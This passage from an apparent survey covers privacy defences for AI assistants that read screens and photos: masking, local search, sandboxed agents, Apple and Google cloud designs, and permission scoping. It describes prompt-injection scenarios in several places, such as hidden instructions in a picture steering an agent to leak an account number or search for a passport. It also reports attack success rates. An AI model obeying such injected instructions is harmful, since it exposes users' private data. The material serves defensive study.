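| Private areas pixelated without separating the elements first | 69.1% | 57.9% | 53.3% |
| All private elements pixelated | 53.8% | 45.1% | 64.2% |
| Only the private elements that the task doesn't need | 57.1% | 47.2% | 72.6% |

The crude version in the second row was the worst masking method on every measure. The last version protects privacy slightly less than hiding every private element does, but the assistant makes fewer mistakes with it. GPT-5-mini still found more than half of the private items.

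Two figures in the paper's summary, a reduction in profiling of up to 58% and a performance loss of about 8%, come from different versions of the masking. The 58% was measured on the smallest model tested, with all private elements pixelated, and the four assistants lost 15–20% of their correct actions under that version. The version that reduced correct actions by 6–10% reduced profiling by 31–47%.

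The test also scored single actions on recorded screenshots, not finished tasks. If masking cut the chance of success at each step by 10%, and no mistake could be undone, an assistant would finish about 31% as many eleven-step tasks as it would without masking. Real assistants can often recover from a wrong tap, so the loss should be smaller.

People may not be able to tell whether a masked screenshot is safe. Sixteen participants looked at screenshots from two invented users and rated 13 of the 16 unmasked sessions as high risk, but only 5 of the 16 masked ones. Yet in 32% of the cases where participants saw little risk or were unsure, a model had correctly inferred the attribute.

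Masking also takes time. On a powerful desktop graphics card, the prototype needed 19.7 seconds per screenshot, or nearly four minutes for an average task.

### Letting the task decide what to hide

Shen and colleagues tested CAPED on complete tasks. They planted private facts in shopping, messaging, health, file, gallery and email apps, among others, and had an assistant based on GUI-Owl-7B attempt 28 tasks. Another model, GPT-5.4, then searched each task's screenshots for the planted facts. Facts that the task needed did not count as leaks.

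Each of the remaining facts had a weight from 1 to 3, with health, financial and legal facts at 3. The leakage score is the total weight of the leaked facts divided by the total weight of all the facts that could have leaked. Suppose a screen shows a diagnosis (weight 3) and a contact's name (weight 1) that the task doesn't need. If only the name leaks, the score is 1/(3 + 1) = 0.25.

| Version | Tasks completed (of 28) | Leakage in completed tasks |
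|---|---|---|
| Unmasked | 24 | 0.766 |
| Names and other identifying text replaced | 24 | 0.752 |
| CAPED without reading the request | 9 | 0.028 |
| CAPED without checking individual elements | 21 | 0.124 |
| Full CAPED | 25 | 0.268 |

Replacing text alone barely reduced leakage, because the pictures and the rest of the screen still showed the private facts. Hiding everything that looked private reduced leakage the most but broke two-thirds of the tasks. Full CAPED completed one more task than the unmasked assistant, but this is probably chance, since the two scored the same on 23 of the 28 tasks.

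CAPED reduced leakage much less in real online services than in the researchers' own mock apps. Leakage fell from 1.000 to 0.217 in the mock apps, but only from 0.433 to 0.347 in Gmail, Google Drive and Google Photos, where the assistant completed seven of nine tasks instead of eight. In one of the failed tasks, the assistant couldn't find a receipt in a photo album because CAPED had covered the thumbnails it needed to recognise the right picture.

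Requests such as "find my latest receipt" are difficult for CAPED because they don't name anything that it can match. It handles many of them by allowing relevant content throughout the app, which was a major source of the remaining leaks. Lists of files cause a similar problem because the assistant needs the file names to choose a file, but the names may mention a divorce or an illness.

The researchers also ran CAPED on AndroidWorld, a standard set of 116 phone tasks with no planted secrets. The assistant completed 77 tasks without masking (66.4%) and 64 with it (55.2%). With masking, it failed 19 tasks it had previously completed and completed 6 it had previously failed. The researchers attributed 7 of the 19 failures to CAPED and the other 12 to faults in the test environment or failures that did not recur under other conditions. Masking more often led the assistant to take a different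 route or use up its allowed steps, and seldom hid a button it needed.

CAPED shows the model everything in apps it has no rule for, including many screens in AndroidWorld. This is the opposite of the fail-safe default Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. Shen and colleagues chose it because many unknown screens are harmless, and they say a stricter setting would hide more by mistake.

### Finding the private items

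Masking can't protect an item that the software doesn't find. Wang and colleagues tested eight large models, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, on 4,080 screenshots from real phone and desktop tasks in which people had marked the private items. A model counted as finding an item only if it read at least 90% of the text correctly and drew a box that closely matched the marked area.

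| Test | Android | Desktop |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed whether a screenshot contained anything private | 89.0% | 63.3% |
| Found a given private item | 52.9% | 13.5% |
| Also labelled its risk, its type and whether the task needed it | 8.8% | 0.6% |

These figures are averages across the models. The matching rule is strict, and a box that fails it might still cover part of the item. But at a rate of 13.5%, a model would find only about three of 20 private items on a desktop screen. Desktop screens are harder because they contain more text in less space. Models also found names and identity numbers more often than items that only indirectly reveal something about the user.

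The models in this test mostly run in data centres, so sending them raw screenshots to find the private parts would expose the data that masking is meant to hide. Smaller models on the device have to find those parts instead, and they miss things too. In *MaskClaw*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) checked their own system's masking on 558 screenshots with visible private data. An automatic check found no problem in 409 of them (73%) and flagged 145 for private text the masking might have missed.

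### Covering a value or replacing it

A black box makes it clear that something is missing, whereas a replacement keeps the screen looking normal. For example, software can replace a real phone number with an invented one of the same length. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches, along with pixelation and scattered blocks. They masked the areas that people had marked, so their results assume nearly perfect detection.

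Two models first tried to recover private items from the masked screenshots. Seven models then planned the next action with and without masking, and another model scored how well each pair of plans agreed, from 0 (completely different) to 4 (the same).

| Method | Items that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not recover | Items that Qwen3-VL-235B could not recover | Average agreement between plans |
|---|---|---|---|
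| Black boxes | 93.4% | 98.1% | 1.97 |
| Pixelation | 94.0% | 98.5% | 2.06 |
| Scattered blocks | 88.2% | 87.1% | 2.11 |
| Replacement text | 81.2% | 87.4% | 1.79 |

Most of what leaked when black boxes were used was text that people had forgotten to mark. Replacement is meant to preserve meaning, but it did worst on plans. This may be partly because the test treats a plan that says "message Anna" as different from one that says "message Maria", although a working system would change Anna back to Maria before acting.

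The choice of model mattered more than the choice of method. Averaged across the methods, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.83, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model built to operate apps, scored 0.55. In a separate test on 970 Android screenshots, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right place to tap 96.5% of the time without masking, 70.6% with black boxes and 72.7% with replacement text.

These tests used recorded screenshots. Wang and colleagues also ran a live phone test, in which task success fell moderately when they masked only high-risk items and much more when they masked medium- and low-risk items too. Success improved when they left visible the private items the task needed, but it was still substantially lower than without masking.

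Some tasks require a private value, and whether it can be replaced depends on what the model has to do with it. If the model only has to copy a bank account number into a field, it can use a placeholder and never see the number. If it has to check whether a £46.20 receipt is within a £50 limit, an invented total of £83.10 would give the wrong answer, so either the model has to see the real total or ordinary code on the device has to do the comparison.

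### Learning what a user wants to hide

The right choice also depends on the person and the situation. Zhao and colleagues note that a figure routine on a reimbursement form may need protection as a bank balance. Their system, MaskClaw, keeps privacy rules on the user's device or another trusted computer. For each screenshot, it looks up the relevant rules and allows the picture, masks it or asks the user.

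MaskClaw's decisions were tested on 832 reconstructed screens for three invented users, who worked in healthcare, online sales and an office. MaskClaw made the right decision 71.7% of the time, compared with 53.3% for a local vision model without the rules and 55.7% for simple pattern matching, which looks for things like card numbers. Of the screens that needed masking, MaskClaw failed to mask 19.6%, compared with 28.3% for pattern matching. It recognised only 37.7% of the cases in which it should have asked the user. A remote model with the full context but no rules asked too often. It received every screen unmasked and then asked the user about 754 of the 832.

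The rules stayed fixed in all of these results. In a separate experiment, MaskClaw turned users' corrections into new rules in five situations, such as clearing photos from a phone or merging two calendars. Correct decisions rose from 24% to 100% on average, and unsafe actions fell from 76% to 2.5%. But each situation had only 8 to 15 tests, and the researchers had designed both the situations and the corrections. When they tried a sample of the learned rules on the main set of screens, the rules corrected five decisions but made seven others wrong. This suggests a correction from one situation can easily cause mistakes in another.

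The experiments also did not measure whether an assistant could still finish its task after MaskClaw's decisions.

### The expense form, masked and sent

Suppose the user has attached the shop receipt, and the phone now shows it above the expense form. The bank account field is empty, but the user has saved the account number on the phone. A list of earlier claims is further down, and a message from a clinic has just appeared at the top. An ideal version of the masking steps would produce this screenshot:

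| On the screen | Does the model need it? | What the software sends |
|---|---|---|
| Field labels and the Submit button | Yes | The original |
| Shop, date and total on the receipt | Yes | The original |
| Last four digits of the payment card | No | A black box |
| The user's name, already filled in | Only to see that the field is complete | PERSON_1 |
| An earlier claim for physiotherapy | No | A black box |
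| The message from the clinic | No | A black box |

The software also tells the model that it can use the placeholder ACCOUNT_1 for the bank account. The model returns actions one at a time: type 46.20 in the total field, type ACCOUNT_1 in the account field, tap Submit. The software converts the positions, looks up ACCOUNT_1 in a table on the phone and types the real number. The employer's app receives the account number without the company that runs the model receiving it.

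The software should fill in the real number only in that field of that app. Otherwise, an instruction hidden in a picture could make the model type ACCOUNT_1 into a chat with a stranger, and the software would send the real number. Shen and colleagues left prompt injection out of their study, so their results don't measure this risk.

If the detector misses the clinic's message, the message leaves the phone. If the software mistakes the total for a bank balance and covers it, the assistant can't complete the form without asking the user. The gallery screen a few steps earlier is harder to redact, because the software has to identify the receipt's thumbnail before it can hide the others. If the user picks the receipt by hand, the assistant never needs a screenshot of the gallery.

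### Cropping, shrinking and blurring ordinary photos

The same steps work less well on ordinary photos. A screen is made up of separate elements, and the app they belong to gives a clue about how private they are. A photo of a kitchen table isn't divided this way, and the private part may be a reflection in a window or the view outside.

Cropping is the most useful of the three when the task concerns a single object. In the colleague's photo, it removes the prescription beside the receipt without the software having to recognise it. The receipt may still show a shop's address, a name or card digits. The software should build a new file from the remaining pixels, because some editing programs keep the removed part, or a thumbnail of the whole picture, inside the file.

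Lowering the resolution often removes the wrong things. Suppose the digits on the receipt are 40 pixels high and a face in the background is 600. Reducing each side of the photo to an eighth leaves the digits 5 pixels high, too small to read, and the face 75 pixels high, which may still be recognisable. This method suits requests such as "find the photos of the beach", where the model doesn't need fine detail.

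Blurring faces makes people harder to identify, but a model can still draw conclusions from their clothes, their surroundings and the people they are with. Blurring also makes some requests impossible to fulfill, such as finding pictures of a particular friend or choosing the shot in which everyone has their eyes open.

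## Searching private data locally and releasing only the result

To find one photo among 12,000, a program needs access to all of them. A picker avoids this by leaving the search to the user. Another way is to divide the job between two programs. A search component on the device reads the whole library but can send out only a few results. A stronger model, usually in a data centre, receives those results and does the rest of the task.

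### The receipt task with a local search

For the shop receipt, the design could work like this:

1. Before any request, software on the phone builds an index. Each photo's entry holds its date, the text in it and a vector that summarises its content.
2. The user asks the assistant to enter last week's shop receipt on the expense form. The model turns this into a search request with fixed fields: receipts, dated last week, at most eight results.
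3. The search component applies the date first, which leaves 80 photos. It ranks these by how well their text and vectors match the request and keeps the best eight.
4. The phone shows the eight to the user, who taps the right one. In an automatic version, the phone picks the top result itself.
5. The phone sends that photo to the remote model, which reads the date and total and fills in the form.
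6. The phone deletes the list of candidates and its temporary copy of the photo. The copy in the data centre follows the company's own retention rules.

The search component has as much access as the most intrusive photo app, so the design depends on isolating it. The operating system can run it as a separate program with permission to read the library, no network connection and no way to return more than eight photos. If the search runs inside the assistant's own app, which has a network connection, only the developer's code separates the search from the network.

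The table compares three versions for one request and for a year of weekly receipts, during which the library grows to 16,160 photos. It assumes the right receipt is always among the eight candidates.

| What the remote model receives | Photos sent for one request | Of these, not needed | Photos sent in a year | Of these, not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole library | 12,000 | 11,999 | 16,160 | 16,108 |
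| Eight candidates | 8 | 7 | 416 | 364 |
| One photo that the user confirmed | 1 | 0 | 52 | 0 |

The seven extra candidates are probably more revealing than seven random photos, because a search for receipts tends to bring up other documents, such as a pharmacy bill or a bank letter.

Searches also sometimes return the wrong photo. Suppose a user needs one receipt a week, and the right one ranks first in 80% of searches and among the first eight in 95%. If the phone released the top result automatically, it would send a wrong photo about ten times a year. Having the user choose from the first eight would prevent this, but the user would have to tap a picture every week and look for the receipt by hand two or three times a year. As a compromise, the phone could release the top result automatically only when it scores far above the second, and otherwise ask the user, for example when two receipts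 are similar.

### What still leaks

The remote model usually has to read the request to turn it into a search, so the company that runs it learns what the user is looking for. "Find the letter about my biopsy" reveals the biopsy even if the letter never leaves the phone. A small model on the device could write the search instead and contact the remote model only for later steps, such as filling in a form.

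Search results reveal information even when they contain no photos. For example, the number of pictures that mention chemotherapy reveals something to the remote model whether it is 0 or 14. Unlimited searches could expose much of a library's contents this way, so the component should limit the number of searches per task and not report counts.

An attacker can also manipulate the search. If the model has read a picture with hidden instructions, it may ask the search component for "passport" instead of "shop receipt". The component would then be a confused deputy, because the request has the correct form and it has the access to fulfil it. Sullivan points out that an upgraded Siri has everything such an attack needs, since it can read private data, take in text from strangers and send things out.

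The software can guard against this by setting the search limits from the user's own words, before the model reads anything else. A request for a receipt from last week would never return a passport scan from 2023, though it could still return last week's pharmacy receipt. User confirmation also helps, because most people would notice a passport among the candidates for an expense form.

### A lasting agent and short-lived ones

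Zhang and colleagues, who argued for applying the 1975 security principles to AI agents, also proposed AgentSandbox, a design that applies the same separation to everything an assistant knows about its user. A persistent agent keeps the user's profile and history and has no direct contact with outside services. For each task, the software creates a short-lived agent. A component called the data minimizer decides which parts of the profile that agent receives, and can ask the user to justify a doubtful release. The short-lived agent deals with outside services through a firewall that checks every message against fixed rules. Another filter checks the short-lived agent's answer before the persistent agent receives it, and the software shuts the short-lived agent down.

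In the receipt task, the persistent side would hold the library and the index, and the short-lived agent would get one photo and the blank form. If an injected instruction took over the short-lived agent, the agent could leak only the photo and the form, and the attack could not continue in a later session.

The researchers tested the design on AgentDojo, the set of email, file and message tasks that CaMeL's developers also used. The figures below are averages over AgentDojo's four task groups.

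| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 44.4% |
| Removing tools that the task doesn't seem to need | 71.2% | 8.9% |
| AgentSandbox | 82.0% | 4.3% |

The 44.4% comes from the paper's table of results. The paper's text gives 58.8% as the success rate of attacks without a defence, but that is the share of user tasks the unprotected agent completed while under attack.

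AgentSandbox blocked most attacks with little loss in task completion on average, although the completion rate in the office tasks fell from 77.5% to 70%. The attackers used one standard kind of injected message and did not adapt it to the defence, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often. The tasks were also text-based.

A more important limitation for private photos is that the main tests used GPT-4o, a cloud model from 2024, for every agent. A minimizer that runs in a data centre must receive the user's data before it can decide what to withhold. On a phone, a smaller model would have to make that decision.

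The masking experiments indirectly suggest how well a small local model might search private data. In the MaskClaw tests, a local model without stored rules about the user was right only about half the time. A larger remote model without those rules deferred to the user on most screens, so size alone did not solve the problem. These tests measured filtering, and searching may be easier, since SparkCat found wallet phrases on ordinary phones without a general vision model. A request such as "the photo where everyone looks happy" would need a much better model.

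### How Siri AI searches a phone

Siri AI, which Apple released on September 14, 2026, is a widely available product that works partly in this way. It can find photos from a recent trip or a hotel confirmation number in an old email. Apple (2026) describes a layer called the system orchestrator, which uses the Spotlight index and the App Toolbox, a component that carries out actions inside apps. Apple says both work "entirely on device".

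According to Apple's developer documentation, other companies' apps can describe their items in a standard form, which adds them to the Spotlight index and lets Siri present them with a reference to the app they came from. An expense app could add past claims, for example. Engadget's *Siri can index more of your personal data* reports that Siri searches Apple's own apps, including Notes and Messages, by default.

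According to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, the device may first send the request itself to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for requests that need a larger model. The server determines how best to respond, including whether it needs the web or information from apps on the device. In the receipt example, the library stays on the phone, but the words "find last week's shop receipt" may go to a server that determines whether the phone should search. Apple says it does not store this data and can't read it. Without Siri AI, Siri does not use Private Cloud Compute.

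The same notice lists other data the device may send to Apple under a random identifier that isn't tied to the user's account. This data includes contact names and the names the user has given to people in Photos, so those names can leave the phone even if the photos don't. Apple also stores Search requests by default, such as questions that need information from the web, and uses them to improve Siri and its search. Users can turn this off with the Help Apple Improve Search setting.

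The main control over what Siri can find is a switch called Show Content in Search, which each app has in the phone's settings. Engadget found that if the user turns it off for Messages and asks for a summary of a friend's messages, Siri answers that it can't find them. The switch covers a whole app, so the user can't hide medical letters while leaving receipts in the same library searchable. It also doesn't apply to on-screen content. Siri can still read a screenshot that the user asks about, and may send it to Private Cloud Compute. Someone who wants to prevent both can choose "Siri Classic", an option in the Screen Time settings.

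These controls limit what Siri can search, but Apple's software chooses what to release from the results, as in the automatic version of step 4. Users can see that choice only afterwards, in an exportable log, and Apple warns that the log may omit recent requests if the phone's face or fingerprint recognition is temporarily off.

The division of work between device and server can also change. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) found that Apple's Image Playground generated pictures on the device in macOS 15.4. By September 2026, Apple's privacy notice said that the device sends the user's description of the picture to a server. In the versions the researchers tested, all from before Siri AI, the system chose between the device and the cloud without telling the user and had no setting to allow only local models.

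### What outsiders can check about Private Cloud Compute

Before sending a request to an Apple server, a phone obtains a signed fingerprint of the software that the server runs, a process called attestation. It checks that the fingerprint appears in a public log that Apple can add to but not edit, then encrypts the request for servers that pass. The request travels through another company's relay, which receives the phone's internet address but cannot read the content. The relay hides that address from the Apple server that decrypts the request.

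Outsiders can inspect Apple's Private Cloud Compute more closely than most cloud services. In October 2024, Apple opened a test environment to everyone, so that researchers could run the server software themselves, and offered rewards for flaws (*Security research on Private Cloud Compute*). Clubic's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* reports that a researcher earned $150,000 for a flaw, since fixed, that in that environment exposed details about requests but not their content.

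Dittmar and colleagues examined the software on Apple's devices and confirmed that it uses the published protocol. They also found that the model's answers did not depend on earlier requests. That finding fits Apple's promise to store nothing but does not prove it, because a server could store requests without using them in its answers.

They also found weaknesses in the tokens a device attaches to prove that it may use the service. They could use the same "one-time" token two to five times and combine tokens from different Macs, although Apple's documentation says that the servers check whether the tokens belong together. These gaps mostly affect Apple's control over who uses the service. Another weakness affects privacy, because each one-time token comes with a value that ties it to a longer-lasting token, and anyone who held all three could tell which requests came from the same device.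 Apple gives all three only to the server that handles the request. It thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol.

Checking what the server software does with a photo is harder. Apple publishes the programs as compiled code, without the labels that make it readable, and outsiders can't rebuild them from source code to confirm that the two match. Husain and Nguyen (2026) add in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* that Apple may publish some releases up to 90 days late.

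Husain and Nguyen also showed why a fingerprint isn't enough. They built two small servers that each processed a photo and returned it. The first kept nothing. The second also ran one step of AI training on a 64×64-pixel version of the photo and stored part of the gradient, the list of adjustments the training would make to a model. They entered both programs in a simulated public log. For all 27 test photos, both servers passed the client's checks and returned identical files.

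The stored gradient was as good as a copy of the small picture. In the simple network that they used, the adjustment to each weight of a neuron equals the adjustment to the neuron's bias, a single number, multiplied by the pixel's value:

pixel value = weight adjustment ÷ bias adjustment

Dividing a weight adjustment of 0.01 by a bias adjustment of 0.02 gives the pixel's value, 0.5. Repeating this for every pixel restored the 64×64 picture almost exactly, from about 48 KB of data. A receipt's total would be unreadable at that size, but the method worked equally well on a 512×512 version, which took up 3 MB.

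The experiment ran on the researchers' own machines, and they don't claim that Apple trains on users' photos. They deliberately chose a network that is easy to reverse. Their two programs also had different fingerprints, so anyone who studied the second program could have found the training step. A public log therefore makes secret copying risky for Apple, because the evidence would stay available, but the phone's automatic check can't rule out such copying. The researchers recommend blocking permanent storage and outgoing connections for software that handles photos, and having independent reviewers confirm that both are blocked.

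Since June 2026, Apple has been able to run the most demanding requests in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* promises the same protections there, phased in over the summer, along with published programs and access to live servers for researchers. It says that Apple devices will accept only software that Apple has approved, wherever it runs. Users now also have to trust hardware from Google, Intel and NVIDIA. Sullivan noted at the announcement that users would largely have to take Apple's word for the new arrangement's security until the company opened it to inspection.

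### Gemini's Personal Intelligence

Google's version runs the search in its data centres, where many users' email and photos already are. Personal Intelligence, launched as a test in the United States in January 2026, lets the Gemini assistant draw on Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and the user's search history. It is off by default, and users choose which services to connect. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) presents it as an advantage that users don't have to send sensitive data elsewhere. No other company receives this data, but a model can now read material that the user may have uploaded only as a backup.

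Woodward, a Google vice president, describes needing new tyres for a 2019 Honda minivan while standing in line at the shop. Any chatbot could have looked up the size, but Gemini also recommended types of tyre after finding family road trips to Oklahoma in Google Photos. It read the van's number plate from a picture and used Gmail to identify the exact version.

Most of this would work with narrow access. A local search could release one photo showing the number plate and one email identifying the version of the van. The tyre recommendation is different, because no single photo shows that a family drives long distances, and Woodward had not asked Gemini to look for holidays. A component on the device might have passed on a sentence such as "often drives long distances" instead of the pictures, but only if it could identify driving habits as relevant to buying tyres. Broad access helps most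 when the user doesn't know which data would be useful.

It also produces new mistakes. Woodward warns of "over-personalization", in which Gemini connects unrelated things. For example, hundreds of photos taken at a golf course might lead it to conclude that a parent loves golf, when the parent only goes to watch a son play. Gemini may also misjudge changes such as a divorce. Google says it tries not to make unprompted assumptions about sensitive subjects like health, and that users can correct an answer or regenerate it without personal data.

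Google says that Gemini "doesn’t train directly on your Gmail inbox or Google Photos library". It does train on limited information such as prompts and answers, after steps to filter out or obscure personal data. The word "directly" matters because an answer can repeat private data. In Woodward's example, the photo of the number plate stays out of training, but Gemini's answer contained the number, so keeping it out of the training data depends on the filter.

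In April 2026, Google extended Gemini's connection to users' photos to image generation. Geo News' *Google just gave Gemini access to all your photos* quotes Google's announcement that Gemini can use "actual images of you and your loved ones" to guide the pictures it makes. This saves a user who wants a cartoon of the family at the beach from finding and uploading a photo of each person. But a photo picker would do the same job with perhaps four photos, since the user knows who is in the family. With either method, the relatives have no say in whether their photos are used.

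## Deciding how much access a task needs

In the family cartoon example, a picker would work because the user already knows which four photos the task needs. For many requests, nobody knows what the task needs when the assistant starts. An ordinary app has a fixed job, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, and an outsider can check the list against the code. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that this isn't possible with an agent. Its job comes from the user's request, and the steps aren't set until the model works them out. The person granting the access is rarely a security expert and mostly wants the task finished.

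Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent told to comment on one issue in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent should be able only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent still needs to read it but no longer needs to write. The software could erase the agent's context and start again with a new policy, which is safe but discards useful work. If it keeps the context, a stranger's text in the issue may influence the new policy. They consider this an open research problem.

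Developers set an assistant's scope in five main ways:

| Method | Who decides | When |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | The user | At each step |
| Preset profile | The user, from a short menu | At setup or the start of a session |
| Fixed rules | A developer or administrator | Before any task |
| Policy generated from the request | A model, with ordinary code enforcing the result | After the request, before the work |
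| Automatic approval | A second model | At each step |

### Asking the user each time

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming assistant approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts.

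The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the results to justify showing fewer prompts. But the setting was equally artificial throughout each session, so its artificiality doesn't explain why refusals became rarer as the session went on.

People also switch approval prompts off. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule to pre-approve some commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the underlying problem approval fatigue.

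By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Some presumably wanted a different approach, so this rate doesn't measure attention to security, but it suggests that people think harder about one question covering a whole task than about fifty questions covering its steps.

In 2024, test versions of macOS Sequoia asked users every week to reconfirm each screen-capture app. iDrop News' *Is macOS Sequoia’s Privacy Focus Becoming Overbearing?* reports that the writer Jason Snell had to approve an app he had used since the early 1990s, and that he warned of "dialog fatigue". Apple then made the prompts monthly. Repeated prompts help people notice permissions they have forgotten, but Microsoft's "Ask every time" setting for agents and the Full Disk Access warning in Apple's test versions of macOS 27.3 both depend on people reading the messages.

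With photos, a user also can't tell from a filename such as "IMG_4471" which picture the assistant is requesting. The system has to show the picture to ask a useful question, so it might as well let the user choose from a picker.

### Preset profiles

A profile lets the user set many permissions with one choice. OpenClaw's setup on Windows offers three profiles. "Read-only" lets the agent see the screen. According to Shivam, "Standard" adds running commands, editing files and converting between speech and text, and "Full access" adds the camera, location and browser control. The user can then adjust each permission separately, for example by always allowing location but requiring a prompt for screen capture.

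None of the three profiles suits the receipt task. "Read-only" can't fill in a form. If the form is on a website, the agent may need browser control, which includes access to the camera and location unless the user switches them off. The profiles mainly group abilities, while the receipt task depends on which data the agent can reach.

OpenClaw also has a separate set of modes for individual sessions. OpenClaw's *Session permission modes* describes four:

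| Mode | Files the agent can use | Who reviews commands |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Reads inside the session's folder | Nobody, because OpenClaw refuses all commands |
| Guarded | Reads and writes inside that folder | A person, unless the command is on an approved list |
| Workspace | Reads and writes inside that folder | A model, with a person as fallback |
| Full | All files | Nobody |

"Read-only" here means something quite different from the setup profile of the same name. The session modes suit private photos better because each session has a folder, so a user could start one in a folder that holds only receipts. But a session without a chosen folder uses the agent's whole workspace. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, the release notes that introduced the modes, says that existing sessions without a mode keep their old settings. OpenAI's Codex has three similar profiles, and OpenAI's *Permissions*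 shows that the widest is called "danger-full-access".

Users can also give different agents different profiles. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* suggests full access for a personal agent, read-only tools for one shared with family, and no file access for a public one. But it warns that an agent outside the sandbox can still read the sessions of an agent inside it. The personal agent may therefore have access to a photo that someone shows the family agent.

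For repeated jobs such as the weekly receipt, the August release added a list of standing grants. The list shows the exact command the user approved, which automation uses it and how often. If the user revokes a grant, OpenClaw has to ask again before the next run.

### Rules written in advance

Fixed rules don't require the user's attention during a task. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which uses mandatory access control, meaning the system enforces rules that the model can't override.

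SEAgent labels every tool with what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, whether its output is personal, and whether that output is trustworthy. During a task, SEAgent keeps a graph of how information has moved between the user, the agents and the tools. Before each tool call, it checks the graph against its rules to decide whether to allow the call, deny it or ask the user. For example, one rule blocks the email tool if highly sensitive personal data has already flowed towards it.

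| Measure | Unprotected agent | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded (AgentDojo) | 39.14% | 0% |
| Correct tool calls, tasks with one tool (API-Bank) | 70.33% | 74.73% |
| Correct tool calls, tasks with two tools (API-Bank) | 79.27% | 71.34% |
| Correct tool calls, tasks with three or more tools (API-Bank) | 63.43% | 67.91% |

The attack figures and the task figures come from different benchmarks, so they don't show how many AgentDojo tasks an agent could still finish under the rules that stopped the attacks. In a second API-Bank test, this time with SEAgent's memory component, average correctness fell from 72.97% to 68.29%, and correctness on two-tool tasks fell from 74.39% to 50%.

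SEAgent blocked only two harmless tasks in the first API-Bank test. In both, the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues say labelling Wikipedia as trusted would prevent these errors. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the label would also let an attacker's text through.

Fixed rules can't take the purpose of an action into account, so the email rule would also block the tenant whose landlord has asked for a passport scan. SEAgent also allows any action that no rule matches, which goes against Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. Fixed rules work best for limits that should hold in every task, such as never reading the folder that contains login keys.

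### Writing a policy for the receipt task

Several research systems write a narrower policy for each request. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) mentions two: Conseca, which generates policies for specific tasks, and MiniScope, which arranges permissions in a hierarchy and grants only those the task needs. *SkillScope* (2026) applies a related test to skills, the bundles of instructions and scripts that people add to agents, by checking whether the user's task both authorises and requires each action.

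For "enter last week's shop receipt on the expense form", a generated policy could look like this:

| Resource | Action | Duration | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos dated last week | Search, and show up to eight matches | Until the user picks one | The phone's screen |
| The photo the user picks | Read | Until the form is submitted, or ten minutes at most | The remote model |
| The same photo | Attach | One submission | The employer's expense form |
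| Date, total and shop fields | Fill in | One submission | The employer's expense form |
| Saved bank account number | Insert without showing the model | One submission | The account field on that form |
| Anything else | Refuse | Always | None |

As with the limits on a local search, the software should write this policy from the user's own words before the model reads any photos, and ordinary code then enforces it. Phones don't offer a photo permission limited by date, so a search component with full access to the library would have to enforce the date limit in the first row.

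The model may still write a bad policy. Suppose the user bought something on Saturday but photographed the receipt on Monday. A policy limited to last week's photos would miss the receipt, and the assistant would have to ask whether it may include this week's. The user answers one extra question and can easily see the reason for it. A policy that is too broad is worse, because the task succeeds and nobody notices the extra access. Fixed rules can reduce this risk by capping what any generated policy may grant, for example at eight photos. The software could also show the policy to the user as a plan, since people seem to examine plans more closely than individual prompts.

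### Predicting what the user would allow

A second model could answer the permission requests instead. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, first studied how people make these decisions. They asked 205 adults in the United States to imagine training a futuristic personal assistant, and excluded two of them for invalid answers. The scenarios covered eight areas of life, including health, travel and finance. For each piece of data, participants could always share it, share it this once, refuse this once or never share it. In a quarter of the 20 permission questions, the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't need.

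In a study by Wu and colleagues, no participant always chose correctly whether to share data with an assistant, and only 18.7% chose correctly for at least 90% of the data. Granting too much access was more common than granting too little. Only 3% of participants never shared unnecessary data, and 90% shared it in at least 15.4% of their decisions. When participants thought unnecessary data was necessary, they shared it 78.2% of the time. They also withheld data that some tasks required, such as passport information, which they refused to share 54% of the time. The researchers had warned participants that the assistant might ask for too much, so people might share even more in everyday use.

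The researchers then built a model to predict each person's decisions. It combined a language model, which was given the person's earlier choices and some background information, with a method that learns from people who made similar choices.

| Test | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| No earlier decisions from the user | 66.9% |
| Decisions from one to four earlier queries | 77.7% |
| All available earlier decisions | 85.1% |
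| The 25.9% of requests with the most confident predictions | 94.4% |

These figures look less impressive given that always answering "yes" would have been right 69.3% of the time, since participants allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the test data. The model did slightly worse than that without a user's earlier decisions and much better with them, but even then it approved 15.2% of the requests that participants had refused. Using only the most confident predictions would leave about three-quarters of the decisions to the user.

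The test also left out "this once" answers. For travel tasks in which the assistant requested files from cloud storage, such as passport scans, 56.3% of answers were to share once and only 17.8% to share always. The test therefore gives little evidence of how well the model predicts the temporary grants that people seem to prefer for documents. The model also did worse on some sensitive data, with 71.4% accuracy for driving licence numbers and 59.1% for payment details, where most of its errors were refusals.

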